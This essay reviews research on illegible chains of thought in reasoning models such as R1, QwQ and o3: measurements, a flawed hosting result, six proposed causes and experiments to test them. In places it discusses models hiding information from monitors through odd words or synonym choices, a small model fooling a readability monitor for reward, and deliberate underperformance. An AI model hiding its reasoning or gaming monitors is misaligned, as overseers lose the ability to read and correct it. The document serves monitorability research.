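Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* is the main attempt to measure how common such text is and whether models need it. He tested ten reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ and Qwen3 235B (both from Alibaba), and six Claude models. He also tested DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1. All answered science questions from GPQA-Diamond, with the answer choices removed to make the questions harder.

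Jose divided each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters, and GPT-4o graded each chunk for illegibility. A chunk that scores 1 reads like someone thinking aloud. One that scores 5 contains a sensible sentence about chemistry with "benz Sibelius" where the chemical benzyne belongs. Text that scores above 5 starts to get hard to monitor. An example that scores 8 is mostly nonsense but still arrives at an answer.

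In the figures nostalgebraist quoted in the forum dispute, R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78 and the two imitators of R1 about 3.3. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, then returned to coherent prose for its final answer. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose attributed the illegibility to reinforcement learning.

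Chains of thought were usually very legible at the beginning and became less legible further on. Harder questions also produced less legible reasoning, even after Jose adjusted for its greater length. He doubted that the models were simply losing coherence over long texts, because the answers that followed the reasoning were clear. Model size didn't explain the differences in legibility in general, although the abstract of *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that larger models trained in the same way tended to produce less legible reasoning.

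### Why cutting the text lowers accuracy

To find out whether QwQ used its illegible text, Jose cut each chain of thought at the first chunk that scored 6 or more and made the model answer immediately from only the part before the cut. The abstract reports that accuracy fell by 53%, while his forum post reports that incorrect answers rose by 36%. Both figures could describe the same result if they are relative changes. For example, if 40% of answers were right before the cut and all others counted as wrong, accuracy would fall to about 19%, and wrong answers would rise from 60% to about 81%.

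Jose also drew 100 samples from QwQ for each question and compared the legible attempts with the illegible ones. The legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others. The average correlation between legibility and success was 0.061, which he treats as no real relationship.

These two results compare different things, so they need not conflict. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model starts mixing in odd words at the seventh. Attempts with and without odd words both contain all ten steps, so they may succeed equally often. Cutting the reasoning off where the odd words begin also removes the last four steps, so accuracy would drop even if every odd word were useless.

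A commenter on Jose's post made this objection and suggested deleting only the nonsensical words while keeping any later passages that made sense. Jose replied that capable models struggle to tell which words those are. When he asked a Claude model to explain one such passage, it only reported being confused. He also repeated the test with 500-character chunks, in case the larger chunks had removed too much good text, and got similar results. This doesn't answer the objection, because he still discarded everything after the cut.

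Cutting reasoning text can also lower accuracy by putting the model in a situation it never encountered in training. In the forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph describes a model trained to make biased decisions on loan applications. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer immediately, even though it had apparently stopped needing to reason first. Biddulph attributes the drop to confusion at the unfamiliar format. If he is right, a loss of accuracy after a cut is weak evidence that the missing words carried information.

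Jose and Biddulph also disagree about what "vestigial" means. Jose thinks the odd tokens may be useful without containing any reasoning, perhaps because each one gives the network another pass in which to compute. Biddulph means tokens that don't help the trained model, though removing them might still confuse it. Further training could distinguish the two cases, since a model that was merely confused should recover once it gets used to reasoning without them. Another commenter gave 90% odds that, after such training, deleting the illegible content would lower the performance of any of Jose's models by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for text as strange as o3's.

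The correlation tests more directly whether odd text beats English. As Jose describes the measure, a positive number favours legible text, so the result of 0.061 is no evidence that training would push QwQ towards gibberish. Even a correlation this small could matter over a long run. If half of the attempts were legible and 40% of all attempts succeeded, it would correspond to success rates of about 43% for legible attempts and 37% for illegible ones. Under the simple selection rule used earlier for the private code, that gap would shift the odds towards legible text a hundredfold in about 31 rounds.

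Strange text might still provide some benefit, because a model may start writing strangely when an attempt is already going badly, and the strange text might then help some of those attempts succeed. A forum user, lbernick, tried to avoid this problem by giving QwQ complete chains of thought it had written earlier and sampling several new answers from each. The less legible chains led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared once lbernick controlled for length.

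### The fault in the R1 results

nostalgebraist had long suspected that badly configured servers produced Jose's R1 examples, and tested this in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Jose had reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that host models. His requests went to a host called Targon. nostalgebraist ran his code again with a different host, Novita, using the same 100 questions, three attempts at each and the same grader.

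| R1's results | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |
| Incorrect, on questions where Targon's text averaged 7 or more | 78% | 48% |

No chain of thought from Novita scored above 5. The three that scored 5 were wordy or full of chemical notation, and none was gibberish. Jose's earlier point about compressed versions of R1 doesn't explain the difference, because as far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts used the same kind of compression. The accuracy figures are the best evidence that Targon's copy was the faulty one. The questions in the last row are the same for both hosts, so their difficulty can't explain the 30-percentage-point gap.

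One detail remains puzzling. Bad hosting should have spoiled R1's answers too, yet the final answers in Jose's data were coherent.

Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that some of the paper's claims lack good evidence. He had also heard from others that the grader gave high scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) likewise describes trouble reproducing illegible text in open models and limits to what a model can detect as a judge. lbernick found that graders disagreed and that some seemed to penalise Chinese words that made sense in context.

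Jose thinks the cut-off test and the missing correlation are still interesting, and that the Qwen results depend less on the host, though he isn't confident about this. The rerun also gives a baseline for QwQ's 3.78, since this grader gave readable text an average of 2.28.

The correction could also support Schoen's view that outcome-only training produces strange text and that DeepSeek's countermeasures removed most of it. Before the rerun, nostalgebraist had pointed out that R1-Zero scored barely worse than R1, which suggested that DeepSeek's efforts to make R1 readable had achieved little. If R1's correct score is 2.28 and R1-Zero's 4.59 is sound, the difference grows from 0.3 to 2.3. But R1-Zero's score needs the same check before anyone relies on it.

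### Six possible causes

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) gives six explanations for strange text, and several could be true of the same model. For the conflicting habits explanation, 1a3orn says how much strange text should increase over training. The other entries in the last column follow from how each cause would work.

| Cause | Main sign to look for | What more training should do |
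|---|---|---|
| A new, better language | Deleting the odd words hurts performance a great deal | Produce more odd text for as long as it beats English |
| By-products (spandrels) | Deleting them hurts little or not at all | Add or remove oddities largely by chance |
| Refreshing the context | Odd text comes in long blocks | Increase these blocks on long problems where they help |
| Deliberate obfuscation | Odd text is more common when a human is likely to be checking | Increase it if training punishes what overseers can read |
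| Natural drift | Penalising odd language costs no performance | Keep changing the language, in no particular direction |
| Conflicting habits | Odd text appears on unusual questions | Cause no large increase |

Under the better-language explanation, a word like "watchers" first takes on a slightly special sense, then other words do too, and the connections between them become stranger. 1a3orn expects the vocabulary of such a language to follow the Zipf-Mandelbrot law, a pattern in human languages where a few words are very common and most are rare. The by-product and refreshing explanations don't require this pattern.

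By-products spread because training rewards them along with the right answer, as with the stray "lantern" in the shopping example. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins several games in red socks and then wears them to every important match.

A long run of filler might refresh the context for a model stuck on one approach, much as a walk can help a person. The model can't stop writing, but the filler would put its old ideas further back in the text and might make a fresh approach more likely. 1a3orn's example is an o3 transcript that repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" many times, then says "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back". One commenter reported silently chanting "math math math" to start thinking about mathematics.

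o3's longest loops came mostly from its safety training, so helping o3 solve problems probably isn't why they spread. 1a3orn expects less odd text from models that can use tools, since a tool call interrupts a repetitive line of thought. But Meta's team saw gibberish return in CWM, especially during software tasks, where the model acted over many turns.

Deliberate obfuscation is the explanation with the least support. 1a3orn sees no way for it to develop unless developers train on the content of the reasoning, and o3's vocabulary doesn't fit it. When o3 worked on ordinary science questions, "marinade" was 8,344 times as common as in human text. In alignment puzzles, where the model had more reason to expect a human reader, the word was 6,943 times as common. A model that was hiding something would probably use the word more in the alignment puzzles.

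Natural drift is like the change in the speech of people isolated on an island for centuries, which doesn't make their language better suited to the place. 1a3orn doubts that such drift explains all of the strange text, because R1 lost a little accuracy when it was trained with a reward for language consistency, though that loss is ambiguous evidence.

Deleting the strange words from a model's reasoning can't show whether they work better than plain English or have just drifted in meaning. If a model had come to use "lantern" to mean "total", deleting "lantern" would hurt its accuracy even if "total" would have worked just as well. A researcher would have to replace "lantern" with "total" throughout, train the model to use the plain version and see whether accuracy fell. If it didn't, the model had relied on "lantern" but gained nothing from using it instead of "total".

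The last cause is a clash between habits that work well separately. 1a3orn compares it to a distracted person who puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. The clash should happen most when a question combines two difficult subjects that rarely occur together. Jose's finding about harder questions loosely fits this prediction, but hard questions aren't necessarily unusual, and his figures combine models with and without hosting problems.

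1a3orn expects the strange text to have more than one cause. A repeated word might begin as a by-product, then spread because it refreshes the context, and eventually become part of the model's reasoning.

### A test of the compression explanation

A small experiment posted on a forum tested whether odd text comes from compression by measuring entropy, which is higher when a text spreads its use more evenly over many different tokens. If p is the share of the text that a given token makes up,

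entropy = −Σ p · log₂ p

If a writer uses the words of an eight-word language equally often, the entropy is 3 bits per word. If "the" makes up half the text and the other seven words share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.4 bits. Leaving out every "the", as people do in notes, raises it to 2.8. So if models were packing as much information as possible into each token, the entropy of their reasoning should be high.

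The poster gave the same prompts to two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other trained only to follow instructions and asked to think before answering. The first version's reasoning had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token. Qwen3-8B's reasoning also had markedly lower entropy than its answers, its base model's continuations and the prompted reasoning of an older Qwen model.

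This counts against strong compression in these models, and it agrees with 1a3orn's finding that DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations saved no tokens. The poster considered it only weak evidence, partly because answers written for users contain varied wording that adds entropy but little information. Reinforcement learning might remove that variety first and compress the reasoning later. Entropy would then fall before rising, but the poster found no model with enough public checkpoints to test this.

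Token counts also leave out order and meaning. Repeating "disclaim" lowers a text's entropy whether or not the rest is compressed, and "scoreboard" is counted the same way even if its meaning has changed. The Qwen3 results are therefore weak evidence about o3.

### Codes and mixed languages that help

A model can learn to reason in something other than human language if its training is designed for that. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trained models to write their reasoning in abstract tokens with no prior meaning. At the start of a warm-up stage, the models used these tokens uniformly at random. Later in training, they used a few tokens much more than the rest, and one dominated. When the researchers shuffled the abstract tokens written by Qwen3-8B, the model did clearly worse on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

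The order of the tokens therefore mattered, which is hard to explain if they were only filler. Some of the loss might have come from giving the model a sequence it would never have written, as in Jose's cut-off test. Still, this is the best evidence that a code people can't read can contribute to a model's reasoning.

This result is poor evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning would find a useful code, because the model received a special vocabulary and a warm-up stage in which to learn it. The small model in *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* had to discover a useful code for itself and never did. At first it sometimes earned its reward by fooling the monitor that judged readability, but this stopped working once the experimenter strengthened the monitor. The sampling argument for the prior predicts this failure to find a code.

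A model already knows several human languages, so mixing them takes much less luck. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that bilingual models became less accurate when the researchers forced them to reason in one language. That drop could come just from disrupting the models' habits, but the researchers also used a small probe to predict where switching languages would help, and triggering switches there improved accuracy. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that denser mixing had no significant effect on accuracy, but that more accurate switching correlated with better results and more fluent switching with worse ones.

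Both findings could be true if the effect depends on where a model switches languages, not how often. Training may then modestly favor language mixing over pure English. A monitor that reads both languages could still follow the text.

Text could carry useful hidden content without looking strange. One commenter on 1a3orn's typology pointed out that choosing among eight near-synonyms, such as "firm", "robust" and "sound" to describe a plan, can carry three bits of information (2³ = 8). Many such choices would add up to a large hidden channel. 1a3orn replied that these words already differ in meaning, so a model would have little reason to build a separate code on top of them. Researchers have also found it hard to teach models to reason in hidden codes.

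### How useless text can become useful

Schoen is almost certain that o3's long identical repetitions have no function, and equally certain that some other uses of the same odd words do have one. For example, deleting "Redwood" from a sentence about who might have designed a test would remove information. nostalgebraist largely agrees that the uses lie on a spectrum, and thinks that removing all the odd words from o3's reasoning would probably damage it. nostalgebraist also thinks the model has settled into a workable but clumsy style that a better training process would have avoided.

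o3 itself seems unable to explain its words. nostalgebraist asked it to think about a phrase made from eight of them, including "marinade", "illusions" and "disclaim", until it had worked out the meaning. o3 tried synonyms, initial letters and simple ciphers. Partway through, it began repeating the phrase and wrote the same 14 words 14 times, without noticing that it was producing the kind of text it was supposed to explain. Schoen considers this weak evidence about function, because a model may use a word in its reasoning without being able to interpret it in a user's message. People can use grammar correctly without being able to state the rules, so he has a point. But the 14 copies are hard to explain as useful computation.

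A commenter on the SPAR experiments, in which small models mostly learned to ignore their own nonsense, suggested how such findings could fit with Schoen's. Unless developers act against it, gibberish might first appear by accident, and models might later learn to make some use of it because it is there. Depending on the stage at which an experiment tested the model, it would then find that the model ignores its gibberish, uses it but could do equally well with plain words, or performs worse without it. On this account, the best time to remove odd text is early in training, before the model depends on it.

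Some developers already do something like this. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning model that the company Zyphra trained without a KL penalty. The training software divides each attempt into chunks and compresses each one, as a zip program would. If any chunk shrinks to less than 5% of its original size, which indicates heavy repetition, the whole attempt gets no reward, even if its answer is right. The developers also track the share of tokens that come from the part of the vocabulary where rare tokens tend to be, because a rise in that share often comes before other signs that training is failing.

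The finished model matched or beat a later version of DeepSeek-R1 on several difficult mathematics and coding tests. A model can therefore perform well when training does not reward heavy repetition, as the by-product explanation predicts. Washbourne and colleagues report no comparison run without the rule, so whether and how much it lowered performance is unknown. The rule applies only to repetition, so it does not prevent semantic drift.

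## Which experiments and disclosures would decide the question

Released models are weak evidence for either side because outsiders rarely know their full training history. Four experiments on models whose training is fully known could test the competing claims.

Each side would first have to name a result that would prove it wrong. For example, the two sides could track the 1,000 words a model uses most in its reasoning and agree that drift is serious once 100 have changed their usual meaning.

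| Experiment | Result against the prior as a limit | Result against the shared network as a limit | Result against the claim that enough training overcomes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer training on outcomes alone | Meanings keep shifting as training continues, even on easy tasks | None, because nothing rewards clear answers | Meanings stay stable through the longest run |
| One network or two | None | Reasoning drifts as far with one network as with two | One network keeps the reasoning plain however long training lasts |
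| Readable and odd starting points | The readable run turns odd | None | The readable run stays readable however long training lasts |
| Translating odd reasoning into English | English works worse even after the model has learned to use it | None | None, because words can drift without becoming more useful |

### Longer training on outcomes alone

To test Schoen's claim that semantic drift is the default, researchers would pretrain a model on human writing that contains no model-written reasoning, then reward it only for right answers, with no KL penalty, length penalty or language reward. They would save copies after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 updates, the last being almost ten times the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. A constant learning rate would let them treat each copy as the result of a complete run of that length.

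The tasks should include some that the base model can already solve and some that it almost never can. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, separated the two by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, their Qwen base model succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts and solved 34% of the puzzles within 1,024. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, these figures rose to 9.9% and 51%. The model must still solve the hard tasks often enough to learn from them. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of 64 attempts will contain a success, and it will learn nothing from the other groups.

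Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis would fail if meanings shifted as much on the easy tasks as on the hard ones. Schoen makes no exception for easy tasks, so stable meanings there would count against his claim.

Researchers would also need several random seeds and at least two batch sizes to tell random drift from steady pressure. They would need more than one base model because when Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, the two models' performance on many other tasks moved in opposite directions.

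Sullivan and Koller have come closest to running this experiment, though with small models and short runs. They also considered only sampling temperatures of 0.3 and 0.5 for training. At 0.5, a word that would normally be a thousandth as likely as the most likely one becomes a millionth as likely, so their models were unlikely to produce unusual wording. A longer run should use a temperature of 1.

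Besides their chess models, Shen and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text, then applied reinforcement learning to copies saved at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Copies with more pretraining did better and improved faster. The study did not measure changes in wording, but the same method could show whether a stronger prior also limits language drift.

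### One network or two

The team that studied feedback spillover has already tried separate networks for the reasoning and the output. To isolate the effect of shared weights, researchers would have to add a reward for clear answers, because a preference for clarity can't spread through shared weights unless it has been trained. They would apply this reward only to the answer's tokens, to avoid the conditional feedback spillover described earlier.

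The results might look like this, with invented counts of words that changed meaning.

| | Reward for right answers | Rewards for right and clear answers |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 120 | 50 |
| Two networks | 120 | 110 |

Rewarding clear answers prevents 70 changes when one network writes both the reasoning and the answer, and ten when separate networks write them, so shared weights account for 60. The other ten could arise because the answer network reads the reasoning, and training it for clarity affects which reasoning it can use. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison at each length of training. Shared weights would be a weak limit on drift if they still prevented only 60 changes when the total number of changes had risen to 600.

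Two networks might also drift because they develop private conventions with each other, a cause that doesn't apply to a single network. Sullivan and Koller cite 2020 work by Lazaridou and colleagues, who saw word meanings shift when they trained language models to play communication games with each other. If a reasoning network and an answer network developed such conventions, the two-network count in the first column would be higher than the one-network count, even though nothing rewarded clarity.

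### Readable and odd starting points

nostalgebraist's explanation of Claude is that a readable start keeps later training readable. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a base model on the same worked solutions. One copy would learn from plain English and the other from versions with consistent substitutions, such as "lantern" for "total". Both would then go through the same outcome-only training.

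If each copy kept its style, the starting point would matter most. If both ended up writing oddly, training must favour odd text or fail to preserve plain text. If both ended up writing plainly, the habits from pretraining would have outweighed the fine-tuning.

Cheng and colleagues' theory suggests that the copies would stay apart. They analyse a simplified model that chooses a strategy and then writes an answer. With a vanishingly small KL penalty, training preserves the starting model's preferences among the strategies that the training problems support most. With no penalty, the model settles on the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. If wording works the same way, a model that starts with 60% plain reasoning and 40% odd reasoning would end up entirely plain, and one that starts with the reverse would end up entirely odd. But the theory leaves out random variation between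 batches, and Cheng and colleagues applied it to strategies, not wording.

In a short run, slow convergence could look like no convergence. If the difference between the two copies shrank by 1% every 100 updates, about 90% of it would remain after 1,000 updates but only about 5% after 30,000. All the runs in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* started from models that had imitated DeepSeek-R1, and there were no matching runs from models trained on odd text.

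### Translating the odd text into English

To find out whether odd wording carries information that English would lose, researchers could translate a model's reasoning into plain English, replace the original with the translation, and measure the change in accuracy. The translator shouldn't see the question, since it might then solve the problem itself.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early version of this test. It paraphrased an increasing share of the model's reasoning and had the model continue from there. If the exact wording had hidden an important code, paraphrasing only part of the reasoning should have disrupted it. Instead, on most tasks, the model reached its original answer steadily more often as the paraphrased share grew. The test predates o3, so it doesn't show whether the odd words in later models' reasoning carry information.

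Accuracy can fall after translation even if the original words hid nothing. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) changed the reasoning of nine open-weight models in seven ways, including adding false facts and random characters. Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it kept the meaning and the original text was already readable. It removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", which help models notice mistakes. Normally, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, but after a paraphrase fewer than 8% did. Three of the models also shortened their reasoning by about 60%, while two made theirs several times as long.

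Researchers who translate a model's odd reasoning would also need to translate some of its readable reasoning as a control. Suppose translation lowers accuracy from 70% to 58% for odd reasoning and from 70% to 62% for readable reasoning. Only four of the 12 percentage points lost on odd reasoning would then be due to the odd words. A translator that preserved "wait" and similar expressions would make the comparison cleaner.

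Those four points would still show only that the model had come to depend on its own wording. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* includes a suggestion from the researcher Fabien Roger that avoids this problem. Researchers would train one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the same reasoning without the gibberish, then compare how well the two copies perform. They would replace words that have new meanings instead of deleting them, as in the earlier "lantern" example.

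### What to measure

The easiest measure to compute is the base model's average surprise over the n tokens of the reasoning, which is the logarithm of the perplexity that Cai and colleagues used:

surprise = −(1/n) · Σ ln p_base(token | the problem and all earlier tokens)

Surprise is not the same as illegibility, as these invented 200-token examples show.

| Text | Average surprise in nats |
|---|---|
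| Ordinary solution, with 0.5 nats per token | 0.50 |
| The same solution with "scoreboard" in a new sense | About 0.50 |
| Clear proof with five tokens that the base model would write once in 10,000 times | 0.72 |
| "Disclaim" 200 times, where the first is equally unlikely and each repeat is 90% predictable | 0.15 |

This measure rates the clear proof as the strangest text and the repeated word as the most normal. It would help to compare the model's reasoning with human solutions to the same problems, and to list the least likely tokens instead of relying on the average. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* also suggests checking how likely the odd tokens were under the base model, which would help show whether the prior had favoured them.

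Comprehension tests are closer to what a monitor needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models. For problems that all 12 had answered correctly, they gave two small models the beginnings of the chains of thought and had them finish the problems. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on this measure. The small models could have struggled because it skipped steps, even if its English was normal. Longer chains of thought tended to score higher, and a reader can succeed just because the answer appears early, but Roytburg and colleagues found that neither length nor early answers fully explained their ranking. On graduate-level science, the scores didn't predict how well small monitors could spot mistakes after controlling for length, probably because the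 monitors lacked the necessary knowledge.

To separate strange wording from missing steps, researchers could give some readers the original reasoning and others a translation with the same steps. If readers did much better with the translation, the wording would be the problem. Some readers should be people, whom Roytburg and colleagues didn't include. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues in which models could still use text that prompting had compressed until people couldn't read it. All the readers should be new to the odd vocabulary, since a model trained on o3's transcripts might understand "marinade" better than most people.

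Judge models are a cheap alternative to human readers, but their scores depend on their instructions. *CLORE* (2026) averages the scores of three commercial models, each of which estimates how much of a response is "illegible or task-irrelevant". A clear digression about football would therefore count against a model just as nonsense would. Averaging three scores reduces the effect of any one judge's biases, but it can't correct a definition they all share.

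To test for semantic drift, researchers would collect sentences containing the same word from early and late checkpoints, hide which checkpoint each came from, and ask readers what the word refers to in each sentence. If "scoreboard" meant a list of scores in 90% of early uses but only 30% of late ones, its meaning would have shifted. The checkpoints must answer the same questions, because otherwise a change of topic could look like a change of meaning.

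Some words would also appear to shift by chance. If researchers tested 1,000 words with a 1% false-alarm rate for each, about ten would seem to change even if none had. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, report that a similar error produced a misleading fall in monitorability late in one of OpenAI's training runs. They had kept every problem where a hint seemed to make the model deliberately underperform, including many where the difference was only noise. They now choose problems using 60% of the samples and measure monitorability on the rest. Researchers studying words could likewise use one set of transcripts to find apparent shifts and another to check them.

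### Why small runs cannot settle the matter

Even with perfect measurements, a short run can't show whether drift will level off. Suppose two theories predict how many of the 1,000 common words will have changed meaning. Let C be the number of updates in a run divided by 100, the number in the shortest run. If batch size and text length are fixed, a run uses C times as much compute as the shortest one.

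levelling curve = 100 / (1 + √(10/C))

logarithmic curve = 24 + 26 · log₁₀ C

| Updates | C | Levelling curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 76 | 76 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 102 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 97 | 128 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 99 | 154 |

Over the first hundredfold increase, the curves stay within about one word of each other, so no realistic experiment could distinguish them. After that, the logarithmic curve passes the agreed limit of 100 words at about 84,000 updates, while the levelling curve never reaches it. If the count could be wrong by ten words either way, even 100,000 updates might not be enough to tell which theory is right.

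Researchers have the same difficulty when predicting accuracy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits accuracy with a curve that levels off, defined by its ceiling, its steepness and the compute needed for half the total gain. Shen and colleagues found that researchers can't reliably estimate a run's ceiling until the run comes close to it, and they fitted logarithmic lines to their own shorter runs. Cheng and colleagues derived both shapes as approximations from the same theory, and found that the reliability of their forecasts depended on the training data and the kind of task. Accuracy must level off by 100%, but nothing comparable guarantees that drift will stop at 100 words out of 1,000.

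A short run could also miss a sudden change. In the earlier example, a private code becomes as common as English after 34 rounds but makes up less than 1% of attempts for the first 22 rounds. Researchers who stopped at round 20 would see almost no drift.

### What laboratories would have to disclose

Laboratories could make existing models much better evidence without any new training. Outsiders would need the following information about each model.

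| Disclosure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every reward, penalty or filter that depended on the reasoning, including accidental exposure to graders | Shows whether plain reasoning could have come from a countermeasure |
| The strength of any KL penalty and how often the reference model changed | Shows whether the penalty limited total drift or only drift since the last change |
| Who or what wrote the reasoning used in mid-training and fine-tuning, and how the developer filtered it | Separates inherited habits from new ones |
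| When training on answers took place | Shows whether it could have restrained the reasoning through shared weights |
| The number of updates, the batch size and the sampling temperature | Helps distinguish random drift from steady pressure |
| Randomly chosen reasoning from successive checkpoints, on the same questions | Shows when each habit appeared and how common it was |

Random samples of reasoning transcripts would resolve much of the argument about whether published transcripts are typical. An outside reviewer could choose the samples after the company had finalized the full set, and could remove dangerous information before publication. If 300 random transcripts contained no example of a habit, outsiders could be 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than 1% of the full set. Outsiders can't collect such samples themselves from many leading models. Roytburg and colleagues left out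 GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers supply only summaries of the reasoning.

The Olmo 3 and CWM releases already cover part of this. In April 2026, OpenAI published most of its monitorability tests and added results to its reports on o3, GPT-5 and two later models. It promised to include such results for future frontier reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. It also says it aims not to put strong, direct pressure on the chain of thought.

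That aim doesn't cover weak or indirect pressure. We also can't tell from monitorability scores whether a model's odd words were in its training examples or changed meaning during reinforcement learning.
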